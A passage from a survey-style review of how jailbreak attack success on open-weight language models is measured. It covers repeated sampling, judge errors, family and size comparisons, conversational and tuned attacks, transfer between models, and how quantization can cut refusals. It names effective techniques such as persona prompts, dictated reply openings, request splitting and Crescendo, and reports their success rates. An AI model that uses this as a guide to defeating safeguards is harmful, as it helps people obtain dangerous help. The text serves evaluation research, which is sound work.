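Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. This can raise the success rate a great deal without making the attack any better. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For *K* independent attempts with a chance *p* each, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

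Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ignored the number of attempts. It reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for GCG. But the first method generated 392 replies for each request, while GCG generated one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

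Real attempts are not independent draws with the same chance of success. Requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests have a 40% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 20%, but five attempts succeed on only about 46% of requests, compared with 67% if every request had a 20% chance. Some attacks also use each reply to write the next prompt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In other cases, repeated attempts may hardly differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which 100 supposed attempts per request were copies of one prompt, sent at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

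The ranking of two attacks by success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. The researchers suggest estimating how the chance of success varies across requests and using that estimate to predict the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

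Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna. In the main test, the Qwen3 judge scored rewording by the target as successful on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. They then gave DeepInception five replies instead of one, and cut rewording from five separate searches to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies, because a single search also has fewer starting points.

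They also tested repeating requests without any attack. Llama 2 had complied with none of the 50 plain requests on a single try, whichever judge they used. When they sent each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Still, the lower figures suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

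An attack that gets many attempts should have to beat the plain request sent the same number of times, which can be hard to do. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each plain request from Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

False positives also accumulate over attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent. With 50 replies per request, it would report success on 39.5% of requests even if every reply were harmless. Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack based on heavy resampling had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

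### Variation between runs

Repeating exactly the same test can give a different success rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this in *The Great Pretender*, using four automated attacks, five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

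They conclude that single verdicts exaggerate success, but the experiment doesn't establish this. With the judge's temperature at 0, requiring ten unanimous verdicts made no difference, so they attribute the drop entirely to randomness in the judge. But requiring unanimity can also understate success, because a judge that recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time would label it harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Without human labels, nobody can tell which success rate was closer to the truth.

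The paper is also inconsistent in two ways. Its introduction describes a higher judge temperature as inflating the success rate, but in its results the rate falls as the temperature rises, in one case from 86% to 32%. It also gives the number of prompts as 10 in one passage and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, one changed verdict changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that researchers should set the judge's temperature to 0 and report it.

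Rerunning an attack can change its measured success more than regrading the same replies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between two gradings of the same replies, but only 0.62 between fresh runs of the same automated attack. Each run searches for new prompts, so it can succeed on different requests.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much models' responses to the same plain harmful request vary. It tested four open-weight models on 876 requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Merging partial compliance with either of the other labels reduced the variation but did not remove it.

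At temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs. Some of these changes came from small numerical differences in graphics card arithmetic, and others came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests whose five replies were identical.

Comparing a model with its quantized build requires a second run of the original as a control. If 5% of labels change when researchers rerun the original, a similar share of changed labels in an 8-bit build is not evidence that quantization had any effect. The direction of the changes also matters, because equal numbers of changes towards refusal and towards compliance leave the overall attack success rate unchanged.

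### Incoherent replies from compressed models

Heavy quantization can damage a model so badly that it produces repetitive or meaningless text. Such text contains no refusal, so phrase matching counts it as compliance. Trained classifiers can make similar errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one that flagged replies consisting only of filler tokens as harmful. Small models can become incoherent even at 4 bits, and one 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B gave incoherent replies 42% of the time.

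An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose researchers send 100 harmful requests to an original and to a badly damaged build:

| | Original | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95 | 57 |
| Harmful replies | 5 | 3 |
| Incoherent replies | 0 | 40 |
| Success rate by phrase matching | 5% | 43% |
| Success rate by an accurate content judge | 5% | 3% |

The original and quantized copies both comply in 5% of their coherent replies. Phrase matching nevertheless makes the quantized copy look much less safe, while the content judge makes it look slightly safer. The quantized copy is less able to answer, but its tendency to refuse may not have changed.

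A separate label for incoherent replies would make this visible, and researchers could then report the share of incoherent replies alongside the compliance rate among the rest. That compliance rate may still not be comparable with the original model's, because the quantized build may break down more often on some requests than on others. If it mostly breaks down on long, technical requests, its rate covers a different mix of requests from the original's. The fairest comparison uses only the requests that both versions answered coherently.

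## Comparisons between model families

Models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen, differ in their training text, safety training, sizes and release dates, so a test can show which model refused more often without showing why. Most of the models compared below were apparently 16-bit originals, although one study also tested quantized versions of Qwen2.5.

### The same prompts for every model

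The simplest comparison sends every model the same prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined 520 harmful requests with each of six well-known jailbreaks. Three were persona prompts: AIM, DAN and Evil Confidant. The others dictated how the reply should begin, banned common refusal phrases or put the request in a poem. A classifier called Qwen3Guard labelled the replies, and the table gives the share it labelled safe, with the drop in percentage points:

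| Model | Plain requests | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 13.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, reasoning mode | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8% | 21.7% | 33.1 |

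Llama-2 ranked first and DeepSeek last, but scores also varied widely within the Qwen family. Under attack, Alibaba's Qwen-7B (2023) scored 79.0%, Qwen2.5 (2024) 35.4% and Qwen3 (2025) 75.6%, so whether Qwen looks strong or weak depends on which generation a study includes. The DeepSeek model, also from 2023, gave unsafe replies to nearly half of the plain requests. It had few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, and its score is a poor guide to DeepSeek's current models.

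Jailbreaks of the same kind can also have very different effects. Among persona attacks on Pangu, a Huawei model, AIM drew unsafe replies to 27.9% of requests, DAN to 10.8% and Evil Confidant to 2.7%. Here too, an average for the category would hide most of the variation.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a wider range, applying 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests. They used the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The table gives the success rate of the median attack on each model and of the strongest one:

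| Model | Median attack | Strongest attack | What the strongest attack was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% | Dictated opening |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% | Developer-mode persona |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% | Encyclopedia article |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | Over 60% | Dictated opening |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | Over 90% | AIM persona |

Mistral's Ministral did worst by both measures, and Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking explicit safety training. For the other models, the median understates the risk. A typical attack succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but an attacker who tried several would soon find one that worked ten times as often. The strongest attack also varied by model. AIM was the strongest against Ministral but not against the others, so a test that used only AIM would understate how vulnerable the others are.

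### Attacks that adapt to the model

An attacker can also change a prompt to suit the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, measured how much difference this makes on open-weight models at 16-bit precision. They gave each model 169 prompts, then used access to its weights to tune the prompts against it and tested it again. A safety model called Octopus-SEval-14B judged the replies. These are the success rates for six of the models:

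| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 39.6% | 54.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 38.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 71.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 57.8% |

The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was slightly lower than for Mistral-7B on ordinary prompts, but 11 points higher on tuned ones. The first gap amounts to fewer than five prompts out of 169, which chance could easily produce. The second is harder to attribute to chance. Vicuna, an early chat model built on Llama, had the highest success rate on ordinary prompts and one of the lowest on tuned ones. Across the 11 models with 6 to 9 billion weights, the rank correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.2, so a model's resistance to ordinary prompts was a poor guide to its resistance to tuned ones.

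There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the tuning, and the two success rates differ by exactly 14.4 points for 8 of those 11 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The results also include a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a size Google did not release. Tuning can plausibly change how models rank, but the reversal between Llama and Mistral needs replication.

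An attacker without the weights can still adapt by reading each reply before writing the next message. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a report from the technology company Cisco, compared this with single prompts. They sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models. In the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo pursued 96 harmful aims using five strategies, including role-play and splitting a request into parts. The table gives the success rates:

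| Model | Single prompt | Conversation, all strategies | Role-play | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 71.5% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
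| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 19.8% | 25.5% |

Splitting, which here meant spreading a request over a conversation rather than dividing it within one prompt, succeeded more often than role-play on all eight models. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points on Phi-4 and at most 8.2 points on any model. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Role-play's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 92.4% across models, while the rates for the five strategies differed by at most 16 points on any one model.

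The Cisco report is useful for its breadth, but its numbers are rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and using one model to write every conversation may have made the strategies more alike. The report does not state the numerical precision of the tested models. It says conversations succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts, but its own figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. Cisco also sells the tool that ran the tests and recommends such products in the report.

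JailBound also compares the two techniques, on Qwen2.5-14B. Before tuning, fictional and other invented scenarios succeeded 31.6% of the time and fragmented requests 16.7%. After tuning, the rates were 52.6% and 50.0%. The 169 prompts covered nine types of attack, so each rate is based on only about 19 prompts, and even the larger gap between the techniques, before tuning, could be due to chance.

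### Model size

Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma resisted jailbreaks in conversations because Google emphasised safety. But the Gemma they tested had only 1 billion parameters, while the Llama had 70 billion. A model that small may be unable to follow a long conversation well enough to give harmful help.

The best evidence for this alternative is *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion weights against 12 attacks, using 70 harmful requests and the HarmBench classifier. Model size barely correlated with average attack success rate (0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1), but this average hides two opposite trends. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, complied less with plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71) but were more vulnerable to Crescendo, an attack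 that escalates gradually over a conversation (0.54).

In an extreme case, MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 52.9% of plain harmful requests, but with only 2.3% inside hand-written jailbreak templates and 1.4% under Crescendo. Its high compliance with plain requests means it can't have strong safety training. Wang, He and colleagues found that models like this tended to give irrelevant replies to complicated prompts, so their low jailbreak success rates come from poor comprehension.

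Results from two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini support the same explanation. The versions have the same number of weights and differ mainly in how much text they can handle. The hand-written templates succeeded 15.7% of the time on the version with the shorter limit and 29.1% on the version with the longer one. The rates for plain requests were much closer, at 14.3% and 17.1%.

Larger models can be safer against plain harmful requests but not much safer against skilled attacks. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat complied with 75.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12-billion-parameter version. When another model repeatedly reworded the requests, the rates rose to 84.3% and 75.7%, which removed most of the larger model's advantage.

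In JailBound, the success rate of tuned attacks rose with model size, then fell. For Gemma 3, it was 24.4% at 1 billion parameters, 65.4% at 12 billion and 37.4% at 27 billion. For Qwen2.5, it peaked at 14 billion. One possible reason is that small models cannot interpret the attacks, medium-sized ones can, and the largest can also detect the harm. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the pattern could also arise because developers train different sizes of a model differently.

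Results for the same model can differ widely between studies. Cisco's version of Crescendo succeeded on 23.9% of attempts against Gemma 3 1B, while the version in the small-model study succeeded on 44.3%. The attacker models, requests and judges all differed. A 20-point gap between two families tested in different papers may therefore be due entirely to differences in method.

### Safety training, reasoning and age

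To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in their later training. Wang, He and colleagues found several. MiniCPM-2B, for example, has one version with only supervised fine-tuning and another with added preference training (DPO). The added training raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 18.6% to 45.7%, and with requests using the hand-written templates from 36.0% to 54.3%. H2O-Danube models showed the same pattern under most attacks.

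Developers also use DPO to teach refusal, so this does not mean that the method is unsafe. The researchers suggest that these models learned from examples that rewarded helpfulness and included too little about safety. A comparison of three models with 1.5 billion weights, all trained to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 or a related model, is consistent with this explanation. The ordinary version had an average attack success rate of 28.9%, while two versions whose training included reasoning about safety had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%. The 1.5-billion-weight comparison shows that the content of late training can greatly affect attack success within one line of models, though the lower rates may come with more over-refusal.

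The effect of reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, is easier to isolate because Qwen3-8B can run with or without it. The weights are the same either way, so size, family, age and training cannot explain a difference in results. Turning reasoning mode on lowered the share of safe replies under attack from 75.6% to 52.0%, and from 64.3% to 41.9% on a second set of 300 requests.

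Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the prompt another chance to lead the model towards compliance. Their scoring of replies may also have contributed. With reasoning on, Pangu refused 86.2% of plain requests, but only 75.0% of its replies counted as safe, so at least 11% of the replies must have been labelled as both a refusal and unsafe. This could happen if the model worked through harmful details and then declined to answer. Whether that is a failure depends on whether users can see the reasoning.

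Developers can train new models to refuse old jailbreaks, which probably explains Claude's early resistance to AIM, described above. But the open-weight results show no steady improvement in newer models. The hand-written templates succeeded on 1.1% of requests to the original Gemma 2B, 37.7% for Gemma 2 2B and 41.4% for Gemma 3 1B, perhaps because the later models follow complicated instructions better. Qwen's scores in the six-jailbreak test fell sharply with one generation and recovered with the next.

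A fairer test of the effect of model age would use attacks written after every model in the comparison was released. JailBound comes close, because a language model generated its prompts. Before tuning, these prompts succeeded on 39.6% of attempts against Vicuna, 21.4% against the newer Llama 3.1 and 35.4% against the much newer Qwen3.5. The success rates do not follow the order of release, though the prompt generator had learned from older jailbreaks that the developers of the newer models might also have seen.

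Large, recent models can also be vulnerable to simple attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested one of the largest current open-weight models for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used the same short text for every request to control how its reply began. This fits Qi and colleagues' results on forced openings. It also shows that a model's score on direct requests can reveal little about its resistance to jailbreaks.

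### Why the same prompt works on different models

Some jailbreaks found on one model also work on another, even one from a different developer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this happens more often between models that represent text in similar ways. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT.

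The similarity measure uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it takes the 100 others whose activations lie closest to it in each model and compares the two lists. If 50 prompts were on both lists, the lists would contain 150 different prompts, and the similarity for that prompt would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The full measure combines the lists for all 10,000 prompts. Using harmless text kept the models' refusals from affecting the result.

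A jailbreak's strength was its average score over ten replies from the source model. The jailbreak succeeded on the target model if at least one of ten replies scored 0.5 or more. The researchers measured how often a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. Strength on the source was always a good predictor of success on the target among the most similar pairs of models, but its predictive value varied widely among less similar pairs. This relationship between similarity and predictive value was closer among models with at least 14 billion weights.

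To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, researchers trained a source model to imitate a target's replies to harmless prompts. They used three pairs of models, each pair spanning two families, and mixed in some of the source's own refusals to preserve its safety behaviour. The training made the models more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the source then worked better on the target. Because the source never saw the target's replies to harmful requests, shared safety training can't easily explain the result. However, imitation also changes a model's style, so the experiment does not prove that the activations are responsible for the improved transfer.

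Measured similarity between models predicts whether attacks transfer better than a shared family name does. Prompts that Wu and colleagues tuned on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 31.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family, compared with 34.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35.7% on Mistral-7B.

Similarity between models helps explain why they fail on the same prompts, but not why one fails more often overall. Kirch and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak prompt would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but often did worse than guessing on other kinds. This suggests that different jailbreaks succeed through different internal features, although the classifiers may have missed a common one. Such differences would explain why a family's ranking changes with the attack.

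### What a ranking can tell someone choosing a model

A ranking is most useful for ruling out models that hardly refuse at all. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat, for example, answered three-quarters of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Large gaps that appear under many attacks, such as the one between Ministral-8B and the two Llama models, are also informative. But they describe specific releases, and the next model in the same family may behave differently.

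An operator's system prompt can reverse a safety ranking. When Wang, Yang and colleagues ran their six jailbreaks without a system prompt, Llama-2 ranked first, with 86.5% safe replies, while Qwen3-8B had 75.6%. A short system prompt telling the model that it was a safe assistant and should refuse harmful requests raised Llama-2 to 95.5% and Qwen3-8B to 98.8%. With a different prompt, which presented safe answers as the model's task, Qwen-7B-Chat scored 96.5% and Llama-2 fell behind all three of the other models they tested without reasoning.

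Safety scores also need to be read alongside over-refusal rates. The same researchers applied their jailbreaks to XSTest, a set of questions designed to expose over-refusal. Llama-2 refused 83.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 42.8%. Some XSTest questions are harmful, so not every refusal is a mistake, but Llama-2's safety score is probably strong partly because it refuses more requests of all kinds.

Results for chat may not carry over to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. An evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits as an agent. This does not conflict with K3.1 Pro's refusal of nearly every direct request, since the two are different releases, but an operator building an agent would need to test that use separately.

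Open-weight models can also become easier to jailbreak over time. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. A published jailbreak that works on many requests will keep working on those copies. A success rate measured in the week of release is therefore closer to a minimum than to a lasting estimate.

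Ranking models by the cost of breaking them would deal with some of these problems, because it accounts for attackers who keep trying. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four closed models this way and found that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. The approach suits open-weight models that people can reach only through an operator's service, but anyone who holds the weights can use abliteration to break a model from any family at low cost.

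These rankings are not enough to choose a quantized build, because quantization can improve one family's results and worsen another's, as it did with Kaya's Llama and Qwen models. Someone choosing between two builds would learn more from testing both with the intended system prompt, several kinds of jailbreak and a set of harmless requests than from the families' published rankings.

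## Refusal before and after quantization

The most direct test of whether quantization weakens refusal is to send the same harmful requests to an original model and its quantized builds. Developers seldom do this because a compressed build usually inherits its original's safety evaluation, as Ferrara points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026).

Researchers began publishing such comparisons in 2024. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, reviewed six early studies, half of which used multiple-choice questions on topics such as bias and truthfulness. Belkhiter and colleagues tested harmful requests instead and found that quantized copies of Vicuna 13B resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found that moderate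 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Few people still run the models tested in these studies, but later work has not settled how quantization affects safety.

Some researchers conclude that quantization weakens safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) states that compression can erase a model's guardrails while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays low. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that quantization may compromise safety. Others conclude that the effect has no general direction, and that one quantized model may refuse less than its original while another refuses more.

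### Builds that keep their quality but refuse less

Kadadekar compared GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ, the three formats that people most often run on their own hardware. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, at up to seven GGUF levels each, plus five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Each combination answered up to 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety, including harmful requests and some jailbreaks.

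Kadadekar looked for builds that a developer would approve after checking only their quality. A build counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality score is no more than 2 points below the baseline and its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B clearly meets both criteria, because its refusal rate fell by 20.9 points while its BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text matches the meaning of a reference answer, did not change.

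Nine builds met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
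| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A tenth build, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly failed to meet the definition because its quality fell by 2.12 points. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B refused less often but also lost quality, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, although those formats account for only 11 of the 51 combinations. The next table compares the formats. Its last column gives the largest change in refusal, in either direction, according to a judge model (Gemma 3 12B). Kadadekar rejected builds based on all the safety measures together.

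| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

The refusal rates probably come from 220 prompts per build, since every refusal change in the first table is a multiple of 1/220. If so, the largest change at Q4_K_M is six prompts. That is reassuring for people who use this popular level, but the result covers only six models, and one of the Q4_K_M builds still failed Kadadekar's overall check.

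The two tables use different methods of counting refusals. The falls of up to 68 points evidently come from phrase matching, since they exceed anything the judge recorded for the same formats. Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S meets the 10-point threshold by phrase matching, with a fall of 13.6 points, but not by the judge's count, which shows no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, which covers the same builds, shows much closer agreement on changes at Q5_K_M, where the largest was 2.73 points by the judge and 3.18 by phrase matching.

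Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the replies. Its labels matched the first judge's 89.9% of the time, and all nine hidden dangers and the near miss stayed in the same categories. No human checked the labels, and two language models can make the same errors, but an error by one judge is unlikely to explain drops of 50 points or more.

Rounding error may not be the only cause of those drops. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ, but the audit has only one baseline per model. Some builds must therefore have run in a different program from their baseline, perhaps with a different chat template. The increases in BERTScore also suggest that something besides precision changed, because there is no obvious reason for rounding to raise a 1-billion-weight model's score by 8 points.

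Other tests of AWQ found much less damage. In Kaya's jailbreak test, an AWQ build of the same Llama 3.2 3B model complied about as often as the original, and a GPTQ build complied somewhat less often. Kaya used different build software and prompts, so the results do not directly contradict Kadadekar's, but they show that the name of a format is not enough to predict a loss of refusals. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results need to be replicated with the original and quantized models running in the same program. Whatever the cause, someone who downloads an AWQ file and runs it with a poorly matched template would still get a model that refuses less.

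### What quality scores miss

Kadadekar's main conclusion is that developers cannot use quality scores in place of safety tests. Part of the evidence comes from the audit's correlations between each quality measure and each safety measure, calculated across each model's builds. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

If quality and safety were unrelated, the six models would still disagree on the sign of most correlations. Each model would be about equally likely to show a positive or a negative correlation, so all six would agree only about 3% of the time, and about 35 of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs by chance alone. The correlations therefore show no dependable link between quality and safety, but they don't show that the link reverses from one model to another.

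The hidden dangers are stronger evidence, because a few clear failures refute the rule that a model with good quality needs no safety test. Other quality measures fail in the same way. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, instead of the weights. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

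Even a test designed to measure safety can fail to detect a loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested several models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safe and unsafe behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B and an abliterated copy of it both scored 73.9%. But when five language experts read the two models' replies to 1,067 sensitive questions, they labelled 7.4% of the original's replies unsafe and 37.0% of the abliterated copy's. Picking the safe answer from a list depends on what the model knows, and abliteration leaves that knowledge largely intact. The early studies that used multiple-choice questions therefore provide little evidence about refusal.

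Kadadekar looked in the wording of refusals for a warning sign that takes less work to measure. In builds that refused less often, the remaining refusals tended to lose their stock openings, begin in more varied ways and run longer. This fits Qi and colleagues' first-token finding. A score based on four such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and the near miss for safety testing, and placed 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group.

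The score has limited practical value. Kadadekar chose its cutoffs using the same 45 builds, although the score gave the same result when the weights were refitted with one build left out at a time. Calculating it also requires collecting the build's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies could count the refusals instead. In the same comparison, the change in refusal rate alone identified eight of the ten builds. Measurements inside the models, such as the angle of the refusal direction, did not separate dangerous builds from the rest.

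### Two sizes of Qwen3

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each in four versions: the 16-bit original, an 8-bit build, an AWQ build and a 4-bit build made by plain rounding. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the replies. Each figure comes from 450 prompts for the smaller model and 300 for the larger.

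| Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: complied with unsafe requests | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| Qwen3-4B: complied with requests to deceive | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| Qwen3-4B: followed explicit instructions | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: complied with unsafe requests | 56.67% | 59.78% | 60.22% | 77.56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: incoherent replies | 3.11% | 3.78% | 7.55% | 42.00% |

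The AWQ 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied with unsafe requests less often than the original, and the 4-bit build made by plain rounding complied more often, but neither change is firmly established. With plain rounding, compliance rose from 14.67% to 19.00%, which is 13 extra replies out of 300. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six if the two sets of replies were independent. Compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.67% to 53.67%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that these requests are more sensitive to rounding because many are morally ambiguous, while the unsafe requests involve more severe violations.

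Instruction following was another misleading quality score. Plain rounding hardly changed it for Qwen3-4B, while AWQ lowered it by almost 6 points. A developer who used this score to choose between the two builds would pick the plainly rounded one, which complied with more unsafe requests.

At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's compliance rose by 21 points, but its share of incoherent replies also rose, to 42%, so the compliance figure may overstate how much safety training the model lost. The researchers marked a reply incoherent if more than 30% of its overlapping runs of three words or tokens were repeats. One reply to a request for an insult, for example, kept repeating variations on "I'm not insinuating".

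The published percentages show how much this could distort the result. Of the 450 replies, 349 counted as compliance and 189 as incoherent. These add up to 538, so at least 88 replies were counted as both. If all 189 incoherent replies counted as compliance, 160 of the 261 coherent replies complied, or 61%. If only 88 had counted, all 261 coherent replies complied. For the original, the range is 55% to 58%. When it writes coherently, the 4-bit build may therefore comply only slightly more often than the original, or it may comply almost every time.

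This build's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Any developer who checked its quality would have noticed the damage, so it isn't a hidden danger in Kadadekar's sense either.

Changing the judge affected Qwen3-4B's measured safety more than changing its precision did. In another part of the study, Agnihotri and colleagues used a smaller judge trained for this benchmark and 426 unsafe requests of the same kind. The compliance rate was 35.9% for the original model and 44.1% for the plain 4-bit build. Under the first judge, the rates were 14.7% and 19.0%, so compliance was higher at 4 bits in both tests. The researchers attribute the difference between the tests to the judges, though the first test also placed five worked examples before each request, which may have affected the replies.

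The study also reports that an attacker can search for text that makes a quantized build more likely than its original to comply.

### Temperature and borderline requests

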